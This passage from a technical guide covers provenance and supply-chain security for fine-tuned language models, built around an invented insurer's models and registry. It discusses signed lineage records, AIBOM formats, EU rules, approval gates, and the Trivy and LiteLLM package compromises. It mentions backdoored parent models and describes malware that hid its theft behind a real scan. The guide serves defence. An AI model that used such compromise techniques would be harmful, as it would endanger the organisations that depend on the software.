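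The system handles LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation by leaving the parent's weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. Each step took between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds to prove for texts of up to 2,048 tokens. The final proof was about 4 to 6 megabytes, and a customer could check it in less than 200 milliseconds. To make the proofs feasible, Akgül and colleagues replaced some of the arithmetic with simpler approximations, which made the model's perplexity 2% to 3% worse.

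If F's training took 10,000 steps of the size in the paper, producing the proofs one after another would take between 47 and 87 hours, while the whole training run in the insurer's record took about twelve and a half. Several machines could share the work. The proof-time estimate relies on self-reported figures from a preprint that apply only to LoRA, so a supplier that retrained all of P's weights could not use it.

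| Evidence | Tested on | Reported cost | What the verifier still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record from an ordinary server | Widely used for software packages | No figure; mainly computing digests | The server, its administrators and the signing identity |
| Atlas | BERT and rerankers based on two-billion-weight models | Under 8% more training time | The processor, the log, the verifiers and anyone with physical access |
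| Zero-knowledge proof | LoRA fine-tuning with texts of up to 2,048 tokens | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step | The proof method and the program that implements it |

None of the three would have exposed the contractor, who altered the claims before training began. The stronger evidence is more useful between companies, for instance if the insurer paid a supplier to train F and suspected the supplier of skipping steps to save money. For a model that the insurer trains itself, a signed record from a well-isolated training service is probably enough.

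### Verifying Q

An engineer who receives Q starts with the file in front of her and works backwards. At each step she checks who signed the record and whether its digests match those in the next record. The values here are invented:

| Link | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Q | The conversion service signed it, and the file's digest is `b6e2…` | Verified |
| Q from F | The conversion record names `b6e2…` as its output and `7d20…` as its input | Verified |
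| F from P and D | The training record names `7d20…` as its output and `a903…` and `4be0…` as its inputs | Verified |
| D | The file list has the digest `4be0…` | Verified as the data used; the truth of the claims is unknown |
| P | The publisher's signature is valid, and the root digest is `a903…` | Verified as the publisher's files |
| P's training | The publisher provided no attestation | Unknown |

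The digests have to match exactly. If a colleague added a licence file to F between training and conversion, F's root digest would change and the conversion record would no longer connect to the training record, even though the weights were the same. Adding the file would therefore need its own signed record. So would converting P from pickle to safetensors, if the insurer did that at intake.

The engineer can also test the link between F and Q directly. The insurer recorded the conversion settings, so she can repeat the conversion on another machine and compare the result's digest with Q's. If they match, she no longer has to rely on the conversion service's record of that link. Training is much harder to repeat exactly, so she has no equally simple test for the link from P and D to F.

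The verified chain ends at P. Its publisher may have trained it on stolen data or started from a model with a known backdoor, and nothing in the insurer's records would show this. The registry entry for Q should state the gap in words that a busy reader will understand:

```
Q to F             verified
F to P and D       verified
P                  publisher's signature verified
P's own training   no attestation; verified history ends here
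```

A single green label reading "lineage verified" would hide the last line. The entry should also distinguish a missing record from one that fails the check. A missing record is normal for a public model, but a digest that doesn't match means somebody changed the file or mixed it up with another, and the engineer should stop until she knows which happened. An inferred parent for P does not extend the verified chain.

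### When the signed record is false

One objection to signing lineage records is that a signed record can still be false. P's publisher could sign a statement that it trained P from scratch when it had copied another company's model. An employee could sign a record that names version 7 of D after using version 8. Both signatures would be valid, and they might make people more willing to believe the false claims.

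CoSAI accepts that signers can lie. It recommends what it calls the claimant model, in which the reader decides whether to trust a signer before believing the signer's claims, and trusts that signer less in future if a claim turns out to be false. This is reasonable for a large publisher, which would lose customers if someone exposed a lie, but it works poorly for a new account whose owner can return under another name. It also doesn't protect people who rely on a false claim before anyone discovers it.

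CoSAI also argues that attackers must compromise several parties to hide their involvement, such as the system that produces a model and the one that signs for it. The TanStack attack weakens this argument. The build process had permission to request signatures, so the attackers who controlled it could obtain valid ones without breaking into Sigstore.

The insurer can make the record harder to falsify by having the training service write and sign it. If the service fetches D itself and computes the digest as it reads, an employee cannot enter the wrong version. Isolation like that required by SLSA Level 3 would also keep the training code from signing anything else. The service will still sign an accurate record of whatever it receives, including malicious code.

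In June 2026 Unit 42 described an attack in which the attackers took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and added unreviewed code to several repositories. The company's normal build process then turned that code into at least 32 malicious packages with valid SLSA records. The records were accurate, since that process had built the packages. Each record also included the commit its package was built from, so a user who accepted only commits from the reviewed main branch might have refused the packages. A signed record is more useful when the reader checks its contents against a rule as well as verifying the signature.

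If P's publisher falsely denies that P has a parent, the insurer may be able to expose the lie by comparing weights, as described earlier. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a free toolkit for this, which Cisco released in April 2026. The toolkit first compares the models' structures and classifies the models as related if their structures are identical. In ambiguous cases, it examines the weights, including the relationships between the numbers that represent each token, because these relationships survive fine-tuning.

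The first stage is not enough to test a claim that may be invented, because unrelated developers often use the same structure and a dishonest publisher would name a parent that fits. The insurer should insist on comparing the weights as well. Even that comparison can't show whether the publisher used the dataset it named. Akgül and colleagues cite research suggesting that nobody can reliably establish after training whether a particular record was in the training data, which is why they make the supplier commit to a dataset beforehand.

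Signed records also limit the damage after someone discovers a false record or a stolen identity. Suppose the insurer learns in July that an intruder has been using its training service's identity since 10 May. If the service signed with an ordinary key and no trusted timestamp, the intruder could have backdated signatures, so every model signed with that key is in doubt. If a separate log recorded each signature when it was made, the insurer can identify the models signed since 10 May, withdraw them and keep using the earlier ones.

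## Publishing lineage as a bill of materials

Outsiders cannot read the records in the insurer's registry. Suppose the insurer licenses Q to a smaller company, which will run it on its own claims. The smaller company and its auditor want to know what went into Q. The insurer won't open its registry to them, because it also holds employees' names, server details and other models. It can instead export the part of the lineage graph that concerns Q as an AIBOM, which some governments call an "SBOM for AI". With invented values, the main entry might look like this:

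```
document            version 1.0, written and signed by the insurer, 10 March
model               Q, version 1, 4-bit GGUF
digest (SHA-256)    b6e2…
derived from        F, digest 7d20…
F derived from      publisher/P, revision d15c…, digest a903…
F trained on        D, version 7, digest 4be0…
D's contents        personal data; withheld
training method     supervised fine-tuning
P's parent          unknown
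P's training data   unknown
software            attached SBOM, digest 58c1…
licence             P's licence and the insurer's own terms
```

The insurer has left out the random seeds, the logs and the operator's name, which an engineer needs to repeat or investigate the training. The customer mainly needs identifiers it can compare with those in a warning. If a researcher announces in July that revision `d15c…` of P contains a backdoor, the customer can search its AIBOMs for that revision and find Q the same day, instead of having to wait for the insurer to call.

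An AIBOM lists a system's parts but doesn't describe its behaviour. Friedman and Leiserson (2026) point out in *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, that modern systems also fetch outside data and call tools while they run. An AIBOM written in advance cannot show what a system will retrieve later.

### CycloneDX and SPDX

Programs can search thousands of these documents only if the documents share a format. Most software suppliers use CycloneDX or SPDX, two open formats that originally covered only ordinary software and now also cover AI.

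CycloneDX treats everything as a component with a type. According to GitHub's *Minimum Elements*, a developer's draft for a program that checks AIBOMs, a model has the type `machine-learning-model` and an attached model card, and a dataset has the type `data`. Since version 3.0, SPDX has had separate classes for models (`AIPackage`) and datasets (`DatasetPackage`). SPDX connects them through named relationships, so the insurer could record that F was `trainedOn` D.

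Both formats can therefore express the links in Q's entry, but a file can be valid without them. Friedman and Leiserson see this as the main obstacle to wider use, because suppliers and customers have not agreed on which fields an AIBOM must contain.

### The G7 minimum elements

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a list of what an AIBOM should contain. The cybersecurity agencies of Germany, Italy, France, Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan issued it jointly, in collaboration with the European Commission. It has 50 elements in seven clusters:

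| Cluster | Elements | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The AIBOM itself: its author, version, signature and the tool that produced it |
| System-level properties | 9 | The whole AI system: its components, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model: its identity, digest, training and licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset: its identity, digest, origin and sensitivity |
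| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system needs |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

The list is voluntary. The group states that the elements are "not mandatory" and create no requirements, standards or legislation.

A few of the elements matter much more than the rest for tracing a model, and some of their definitions are loose. The **model hash** is a digest that the group says may cover the weights, the model file or other related files. A supplier of a safetensors package could therefore give the digest of the weights alone, and a customer would not notice a changed template. The insurer should use the root digest of the whole package.

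Predecessor models have no element of their own and belong under "model description", together with the model's abilities and limitations. A supplier may write "based on a popular open model" there, which doesn't let a search program identify the predecessor. The **dependency relationship** element is a better place because it can record that one component is largely derived from another, although the group defines it for software. If the insurer also records the links from Q to F and from F to P there, a program can follow the chain.

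Training properties cover the kinds of training a model went through, such as supervised learning or fine-tuning, and may consist of a link to a model card. The dataset elements are more detailed and include a digest, the dataset's sensitivity, any earlier dataset it came from, and its provenance, meaning its sources and how it was collected, cleaned and labelled. But the list has no separate element for which dataset trained which model. If an AIBOM covers several models and datasets, the customer would have to work that out from the descriptions, unless its author uses the links that CycloneDX and SPDX provide.

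The **author's signature** comes from whoever wrote the AIBOM, who isn't necessarily the model's producer. If a consultant writes an AIBOM for P from public information, the consultant's valid signature does not mean P's publisher has confirmed any of it.

Friedman and Leiserson argue that a list with no mandatory elements cannot serve as a minimum. They also find elements such as "security controls" too open-ended for two companies to fill in the same way, and criticise the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group for drawing up the list without broad public participation. They propose a shorter list of about twenty fields as a starting point. It gives model lineage its own field, which would suit the insurer better than the G7's description field. The G7 group presents its list as a first step and accepts that an AIBOM improves security only when used alongside other tools, such as vulnerability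 scanners.

### The general list for software

The G7 elements supplement a general list for all software. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the 2026 edition of that list, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, on 29 July with 17 partner organisations. It replaces a US list from 2021 and has 17 data fields, including each component's producer, version, digest and licence. It applies to AI systems but adds no fields for them.

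The new edition asks for every component in the software, including indirect dependencies, while the old one asked only for top-level components. If a flaw turns up in an indirect dependency, the smaller company should be able to find that library in Q's SBOM, or conclude from its absence that Q is safe from the flaw. CISA also asks for a new SBOM with every version. But an SBOM may leave out files that are not code, so it could meet the general list without mentioning the weights.

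An author who leaves a field empty should state whether the information is unknown or withheld, as Q's entry does for P's parent and D's contents. This tells the customer whether to press the insurer for the information, since the customer would gain nothing by asking if the insurer never had it.

### How complete are AIBOMs for public models?

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (July 2026) tested what a free automatic generator from the security organisation OWASP can find out about public models. They ran it on all 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads in a snapshot of 2.9 million. The generator reads the model card, configuration and other public information on Hugging Face, writes an AIBOM in CycloneDX format and scores the result out of 100.

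The score has five categories, each with a weight:

category points = (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × weight

The generator adds up the points and subtracts a percentage if too many important fields are missing. The mean score was 54.3, and every model scored between 46.6 and 68.7. Multiplying each weight by the mean coverage shows where the points came from:

| Category | Weight | Mean coverage | Mean points |
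|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.0% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.8% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.5% | 5.9 |
| External links | 10 | 68.0% | 6.8 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.0 |

Publishers supply less of what a customer needs than the score of 54 suggests. Every model gets 20 points before its publisher has documented anything, because the generator itself fills in the required fields, such as the name of the format and the document's serial number. The model card, the category closest to the customer's questions, earned less than 6 of its 30 points.

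The results for individual fields are more useful than the score:

| Field | Share of AIBOMs that contain it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and package identifier | 100% |
| Description of any kind | 99.99% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to version control | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a paper | 13.5% |
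| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The two description rows show why counting filled fields can mislead. Nearly every AIBOM had a description and would have passed a rule requiring one, but only 211 of the 97,940 had more than a placeholder.

Publishers are probably not to blame for every gap. It is hard to believe that not one of 97,940 model cards mentions an intended use, so the generator most likely fails to recognise this information or put it in the right field. Erfan and colleagues accept that the generator's extraction method may affect the results. They checked 100 AIBOMs by hand, but only to confirm that their program had copied the scores correctly. Without a comparison with the model cards, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the generator rather than from publishers. The sample also excludes private models,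 so the results do not describe companies' own registries.

The study gives no figures for a parent model or a file digest, the two fields that the insurer needs most for tracing, which limits what a customer can learn from a high score. Many of the 269 models with the top score were GGUF versions of well-known models that someone else had redistributed. A stranger's GGUF copy of P might therefore score as well as any model on the hub, even with no record of how the stranger made it.

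### A generator repeats what the publisher wrote

Even a perfect generator could only copy a model card's claims. If P's publisher names the wrong parent, the AIBOM will contain the same error, and if the publisher never mentions P's training data, no generator can find it in the card.

The insurer can do better for F and Q because it has its own signed records. A program can copy the digests and links from those records into the AIBOM. Erfan and colleagues mention a research tool, AIBoMGen, that produces a signed AIBOM during training, with digests and details of the software environment.

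For P, the insurer still has to rely partly on the publisher, so it should mark the source of each value, for example "digest: computed by the insurer" and "licence: declared by the publisher". Otherwise the smaller company may assume the insurer has checked everything in a document it signed.

### What the law requires

No EU law yet requires an AIBOM by that name, but two laws require some of the same information.

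The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. According to Friedman and Leiserson's summary of Annex IV, this documentation covers the system's architecture and software components, its training methods and datasets, the origin of the data, and the testing procedures. An AIBOM could supply much of this information. The EU kept the requirement when it amended the Act in July 2026, but smaller companies may now use a simplified form that the Commission has to draw up.

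The amendment also postponed the duty, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

Q may fall outside these rules. The listed fields include assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but Q only helps to process claims. That could change if the smaller company adapted Q to price health insurance. The smaller company would then become the provider of a high-risk system, and the insurer would have to give it the necessary documentation, tell it about known limitations and provide access for testing. The amended Article 25 exempts the insurer from these duties if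 it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so an insurer that does not want them should put that condition in the licence.

P's publisher may have to publish a summary of the content used to train P, because Article 53 of the AI Act as adopted requires this of providers of general-purpose models. The summary would help the insurer less than a list of datasets with digests, because the insurer could not use it to check whether P was trained on a particular file.

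The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. CISA lists it among the laws that require an SBOM. Manufacturers must include the SBOM in their technical documentation but do not have to publish it. As adopted, the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027 and requires the SBOM to cover at least the top-level dependencies, so it is less demanding than the 2026 guidance. The requirement covers software components, so an SBOM could meet it without naming D or P's parent. An insurer that uses Q only on its own servers is not selling a product, but one that sells a program containing Q probably is.

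According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system that is covered by the Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions in it also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The system still needs the training data documentation that the AI Act requires.

Governments have also published non-binding guidance. TechInformed's *CISA G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* describes international guidance on AI supply-chain risks, first published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026. It warns that third-party pre-trained models and datasets can introduce their own risks.

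| Text | Status | What it asks for | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, technical documentation | Law, for high-risk systems | A description of the system, its training data and its testing | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Law, for products with digital elements | An SBOM in the technical documentation | Applies in full from 11 December 2027 |
| G7 minimum elements | Guidance | 50 elements of an AIBOM | May 2026 |
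| General SBOM minimum elements | Guidance | 17 data fields for all software | July 2026 |
| International advice on AI supply chains | Guidance | Attention to risks from third-party models and data | October 2025, updated March 2026 |

A contract can make any of this guidance binding. If the smaller company's contract calls for an AIBOM with the G7 elements, the insurer has to supply one even if no law requires it. Friedman and Leiserson give the example of the payment card industry, whose private security standard already requires an inventory of software components.

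### How much to disclose about the data

Friedman and Leiserson argue that disclosure lets customers respond to a new threat at once, because they know what their systems contain. They also argue that buyers who cannot tell a carefully sourced model from a careless one have little reason to pay more for the careful one, and suppliers have little reason to source carefully.

Suppliers also have reasons to withhold lineage information. Many of the largest developers treat their training data and their models' lineage as trade secrets, since a detailed list could show competitors which sources were worth buying. People whose work is on the list might also sue. The insurer's main reason is privacy, because D consists of customers' claims. An exact list of library versions would also help an attacker choose which known flaw to try, but that is a reason to control who receives the list, not to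 stop making one.

These reasons justify withholding the claims in D, but not D's existence, version or digest. Most of the proposed compromises separate the two in a similar way:

- **Marking the gap.** The supplier leaves the field in the document and states that it is withholding the value. CISA adds that customers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the missing information is essential.
- **Answering a narrower question.** A European customer may only want to know whether anyone collected the training data outside the protection of a privacy law. The supplier can sign a statement about that without naming its sources.
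- **Using an outside assessor.** An auditor reads the full records in confidence and reports whether they meet the customer's conditions.
- **Keeping the inventory private.** The supplier promises by contract to maintain complete records and to answer questions when a new risk appears.

A private inventory is the easiest to introduce, and Friedman and Leiserson suggest requiring one before customers and suppliers agree on the contents of an AIBOM. They acknowledge that the customer has to ask every supplier about every new threat and believe the answers, and that a supplier with a vaguely worded duty may keep poor records. They therefore treat a private inventory as a step towards a required AIBOM.

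For P, disclosure lets the smaller company act alone, because anyone may publish a warning about a public model and the AIBOM contains the name and revision to search for. But no outsider will publish a warning about D, which is version 7 of a private claims dataset, so the company could hold a perfect AIBOM and still not learn that a contractor had altered the data. For private data, the company should ask the insurer for a contractual promise to tell it promptly if anything turns out to be wrong with D. The AIBOM entry then shows which of the company's models the warning concerns.

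## Approving a model, enforcing the decision and withdrawing it

Before the insurer licenses Q or lets its own staff use it, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The registry now holds scans, test results, lineage records and signatures for Q, and some of them have gaps. If reviewers judge these gaps differently, teams with deadlines will soon learn to choose the most lenient reviewer. The insurer can prevent this by setting rules in advance that decide most cases.

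### The decision table

An approval gate is a rule for deciding, from the evidence held, whether people may use a model version. Under the insurer's rule, a finding blocks approval, goes to a reviewer or is only recorded. The table below extends the earlier table, which covered scans of individual files, to the rest of the evidence.

| Evidence | Blocks approval | Goes to a reviewer | Only recorded |
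|---|---|---|---|
| Digests | A file that has changed, is missing or is not on the list | – | The full list |
| File scans | Malicious code; a scan that is missing or did not finish | Findings that often prove harmless, such as an unusual template | Clean results, with the scanner's version |
| Behavioural tests | A result outside the limits set beforehand; no test of this exact file; an expired test | An unexplained change within the limits | Other results within the limits |
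| Lineage of the insurer's own models | No record of the parent, the dataset or the training run | A filtering step that somebody described only in words | The complete record |
| Lineage of downloaded models | A parent with a known backdoor | An unknown parent; an inferred parent that contradicts the publisher's claim | Unknown training data |
| Signatures | A signature that fails verification | No signature from the publisher | A valid signature and the signer's identity |

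Missing evidence can lead to any of the three outcomes, depending mainly on whether the insurer could produce it. A scan takes minutes to run, so there is no good reason to approve a model without one. But P's publisher may never name a parent, and blocking every model without a named parent would rule out most models on Hugging Face. The reviewer can instead ask for a comparison of weights or a trigger search, or approve the model for a narrower use. If the training data is unknown, the reviewer just records that, because so many public models have this gap and a reviewer can do little about it.

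A test result can expire even if neither the model nor the test has changed. Repair prices rise, customers report new kinds of damage and people find new jailbreaks, so last year's pass is weaker evidence of how the model will handle this year's claims. The insurer might accept a task test result for six months and a safety test result for three. These periods are guesses, and the insurer should shorten them if repeat tests often give different results.

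### The decision on Q

Suppose the registry holds these invented results for Q on 9 March:

| Evidence | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Digests | All match | Recorded |
| File scans | Template identical to the publisher's; nothing after the last tensor | Recorded |
| Task test | No serious errors in 300 claims | Recorded |
| Safety test | Run on F but not on Q | Blocks approval |
| Libraries | A known flaw, not yet fixed, in a function that Q's server never calls | Reviewer |
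| P's parent | Unknown | Reviewer |
| P's training data | Unknown | Recorded |

Q cannot go into use that morning, although nothing bad has turned up. An engineer runs the safety test on Q in the afternoon, and Q refuses harmful requests as often as F does. The reviewer then considers the two open questions. She accepts the unknown parent because P has a valid signature from a well-known publisher and Q will only suggest decisions that a claims handler confirms. Her approval states that Q is to be used in this way. If another department later wants Q to settle claims by itself, that department needs a new approval.

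The library flaw requires an exception, which she records:

```
model          Q, digest b6e2…
finding        known flaw in an image library, no fix available
reason         Q's server never calls the affected function
condition      the server has no outside connection
requested by   A. Meyer
granted by     the security reviewer
ends           9 June
```

An exception needs an end date because the reason for it may stop being true. The library's developers may publish a fix, or a colleague may start using the affected function. With an end date, somebody has to renew the exception to keep it in force, rather than remember to cancel it. The registry should warn Q's owner two weeks before the exception ends, so that claims handling does not stop unexpectedly on 9 June. Malicious code and changed files should never qualify for an exception. If reviewers keep granting the same exception, the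 insurer should probably change the rule.

### Why the uploader should not approve

The engineer who built F has spent weeks on it and can probably explain away any odd result. She may be right, but someone with less at stake should decide whether to approve F. Separating the two roles also helps if a criminal steals her account, because he can upload a model but needs a second account to approve it. Likewise, the training service has to upload F, so it should not be able to set the tag that marks F as approved.

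A signature does not replace this separation. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) describes a case in which a model team signs its own pass on a robustness test. A program that only verified signatures released the model because the signature was genuine, but one that also checked who was allowed to sign robustness results rejected it.

Anyone who can edit the decision table can get any model approved, so a second person should also approve changes to the table. In a small company, that person may have to come from another department.

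### When an earlier result still counts

If the insurer repeated every check after every small correction, staff would spend much of their time waiting for results they already had. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla set out six conditions under which an old result may stand in for a new one:

1. Someone whom the policy authorises for this check signed the result.
2. The policy's requirements for the check have not changed.
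3. The intended use, the deployment setting and the risk level are the same.
4. Every input that the policy lists for the check has the same digest as before.
5. The result has not expired.
6. The result was a pass.

Suppose P's publisher corrects the chat template in a safetensors package. The scan of the weights file is still valid because the file's digest hasn't changed, but the behavioural test results are no longer valid because the template is one of the tests' inputs.

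In Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's proposed design, a planner program chooses which checks to repeat, and a separate gate decides on release. The gate takes the list of mandatory checks from the current policy and looks for a valid result for each. If any result is missing or fails one of the six conditions, the gate holds the release, which engineers call failing closed. The gate never reads the planner's output, so a mistake in the planner can cause extra work or delay but cannot make the gate release a model without the required results.

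The researchers built a prototype and tried to get nine faulty releases past it, including one with an edited result, one with a result from a different deployment and one with a falsely low risk level. The prototype stopped eight. A second gate, which released a model whenever all scheduled checks had passed, stopped one. A third, which verified signatures but not who signed or which files the result described, stopped three. The tests checked the prototype's logic on cases the researchers had chosen, so they don't show how it would fare against a determined attacker.

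All three gates missed the ninth case, in which a fairness test used a definition of customer groups that nobody had listed among its inputs. When somebody changed the definition, every listed digest stayed the same, so the old pass still looked valid. The insurer could make the same mistake if its test for biased claims decisions read repair firms' names from an unlisted file.

### The replay of 714 pipelines

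To measure how often this happens, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), an open-source tool that divides a machine-learning project into stages, such as cleaning the data, training and evaluation. A file lists each stage's command, inputs and outputs, and DVC reruns a stage only if one of these has changed.

In October 2026 the researchers collected 3,524 candidate projects from public code searches and kept 714 that had enough usable history and were not copies of one another. For each of the 38,083 commits in these projects, a program worked out which stages DVC would have rerun. It also traced the code each stage imported and the configuration files named in that code. If any of this code or these files had changed and DVC would still have kept the old result, the researchers counted a stale reuse.

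They compared five rules for deciding what to rerun:

| Rule | Stage runs avoided | Commits with stale reuse | The same, counting changes to libraries and other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Follow the listed inputs | 83.4% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Add imported code to the list | 81.6% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Add imported code and the software environment | 73.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
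| Rerun everything if an unlisted file changes | 45.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Stale reuse occurred at least once in 31% of the projects. It was most common in evaluation stages, where 4.9% of reused results were stale, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. This is a problem for a registry because approvers rely on evaluation results.

The researchers examined 40 cases by hand and found a real unlisted input in 36 of them. In 14 of those 36, the change had plausibly altered the result. In the other 22 it was harmless, such as a new function that nothing used. The other four of the 40 cases were mistakes by their program. On these figures, roughly 1.2% of all commits reused a result that was probably wrong.

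One affected project is the model that the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois uses to estimate home values. In January 2024 somebody corrected one line in the script that calculates how fair the valuations are. The script was not among the listed inputs, so DVC would have kept the old fairness figures. The maintainers added the scripts to the list in August 2024. The replay found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits before that change and in none of the 141 after it. The study does not establish that the office published outdated figures.

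A company would probably save less than 83.4%. That figure is measured against rerunning every stage after every commit, including the 18% of commits that changed only documentation. A company that tests only the versions it plans to release has more changes to cover each time, so fewer old results remain valid. The saving is also measured in runs, not hours, and many public projects are coursework or hobbies.

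There is less evidence about the damage. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried to rerun 40 flagged stages, but only three completed with consistent results, and the output had changed in one of them. Most of the others failed because the project lacked a file, package or other dependency.

The insurer would probably do best to add imported code and the software environment to each check's list of inputs. A program can find the imports, and the digest of the container image covers most of the environment. The insurer can also repeat a random sample of the checks it would otherwise skip. If it repeats a share *s* of them, an incomplete list that matters in *n* releases goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. With *s* at 10%, that probability is still 35% after ten such releases. When a repeated check exposes a missing input, the insurer should regenerate all its lists. In the replay, adding only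 the missing input removed 22% of stale reuse, while switching the project to automatic lists removed 55%.

Language models may answer the same question differently on each run, so a pass on an old test can replace a new test only if both tests use the same statistical rule, such as no serious errors in 300 randomly chosen claims.

### Enforcing the decision at deployment

Marking an entry "approved" does not stop anyone from running a different file. To enforce the decision, the insurer first has to make stored versions permanent, so that nobody, including an administrator, can replace the files of version 1 of Q. A correction becomes version 2 and goes through the checks. People can still use an alias such as `champion` in conversation, but the deployment settings should identify the model by its digest, so that moving the alias does not change which model runs in production.

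When a server is about to load Q, a program on it takes five steps:

1. It reads Q's digest from the deployment settings.
2. It fetches the approval for that digest and verifies that the approval service signed it.
3. It checks that the approval covers this use, that no exception has ended and that nobody has withdrawn Q or anything Q came from.
4. It recomputes the digests of the files it received and compares them with the approved list.
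5. It starts Q with only the permissions that the approval names.

Nirujan and colleagues describe how companies can write such rules so that a policy engine, like the open-source Open Policy Agent, evaluates them automatically. The engine then blocks an update that breaks a rule, even if nobody has noticed the violation. The fifth step follows Tan and colleagues, who recommend limiting a deployed model's access to the network and the file system and sending its logs to a central store. The access limits reduce the damage from a model that should not have passed.

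The checks are fast enough for practical use. The prototype gate usually verified nine results in less than half a millisecond. Computing the digest of a five-gigabyte file takes about five seconds at one gigabyte per second, which is acceptable each time a server starts.

The insurer has to decide what happens if the approval service is offline. If servers cannot start without it, a fault in one small program could halt claims handling. If servers start anyway, an attacker can switch off the service to avoid the check. As a compromise, each server could keep a signed list of approvals valid for a day, but then a withdrawal might take a day to take effect on a server that is cut off.

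An engineer can still bypass these controls by copying a model to a machine by hand, so the insurer should regularly list the model files on its servers and compare their digests with the approved ones.

### Scanning approved models again

Q's files stay the same after approval, but scanners improve and vulnerability databases gain new entries, as happened with PickleScan and diffusers. A model that passed a check in April might therefore fail the same check in June.

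Most repeat checks take little work. When someone adds a flaw to a vulnerability database, a program can search the registry's lists of libraries without opening a model. When an update lets a scanner detect a new kind of attack, the insurer has to scan the stored files again, starting with those in use. Each result should include the scanner's version, so that the insurer can find the models that only the old version has examined. A new finding goes through the decision table like any other, and a blocking finding suspends the model's approval.

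Some companies rescan automatically whenever a new version of the scanner is released. The news site LWN reports that many GitHub projects did this with Trivy, a widely used open-source scanner, because its releases normally include tests for newly discovered flaws. In March 2026, attackers exploited this practice to target those projects.

### The Trivy and LiteLLM compromises

Aqua Security, which develops Trivy, describes the attack in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). In late February attackers used a misconfigured automation job to steal an access token. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. They also pointed 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action`, which runs Trivy in automated builds on GitHub, to malicious code.

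Projects that had used the same tag for years began running different code without changing anything themselves. The new script stole passwords and keys from the build machine, then ran the real scan, so engineers saw the results they expected. The attackers copied the authors, dates and messages of the original commits, which made the history look normal at a glance. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags. Aqua Security concludes that only a full commit identifier gives reliable protection.

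According to GCVE's *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' advisory, the malicious release was available for about three hours and the altered `trivy-action` for about twelve. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions.

Two days later, malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that connects programs to language models, appeared on PyPI, the main index of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces them to an access token exposed through Trivy. In their *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM's developers say only that they believe the compromise began with the Trivy scanner in their build process. The attackers bypassed that process and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI.

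LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, because PyPI runs the index and publishes a breakdown of the time. LiteLLM also advises treating installations made during a window of more than five hours as possibly affected. A company should therefore search for the two version numbers, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, without relying on the shorter window.

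In that time, the malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI compared this with the usual download rate and estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations accept whatever version is newest. The official LiteLLM container image was unaffected because its developers had specified an exact version of every library in it.

PyPI recommends a lock file that contains the digest of every package. The output of `pip freeze` is not enough, since it records only names and versions. PyPI also recommends waiting, for instance three days, before installing a new release. Three days would have been more than enough to avoid the malicious LiteLLM packages and Trivy 0.69.4, provided someone else found the malware first, as happened in these cases. Urgent security fixes need a way to bypass the delay. A rule based on commit dates might not have stopped the altered `trivy-action` tags, because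 the attackers had copied the old dates.

The insurer should therefore pin the scanner's exact version by digest and test each new version before using it. Where the scanner allows it, the list of known flaws can update daily while the program itself stays on the tested version. The insurer's scanning machine has no lasting credentials and no outside connection, so the Trivy malware would have had little to steal there and no way to send it out. The insurer's ordinary software builds need the same care. A malicious scanner could also report every file as clean, though Aqua Security does not say that the compromised Trivy did. If a scanner is found to be compromised, the insurer should repeat every scan that used it.

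### Flaws in the registry itself

An intruder who controls the registry may not need to evade a scanner. At least six relevant flaws in MLflow, the open-source registry described at the start, were published in 2026.

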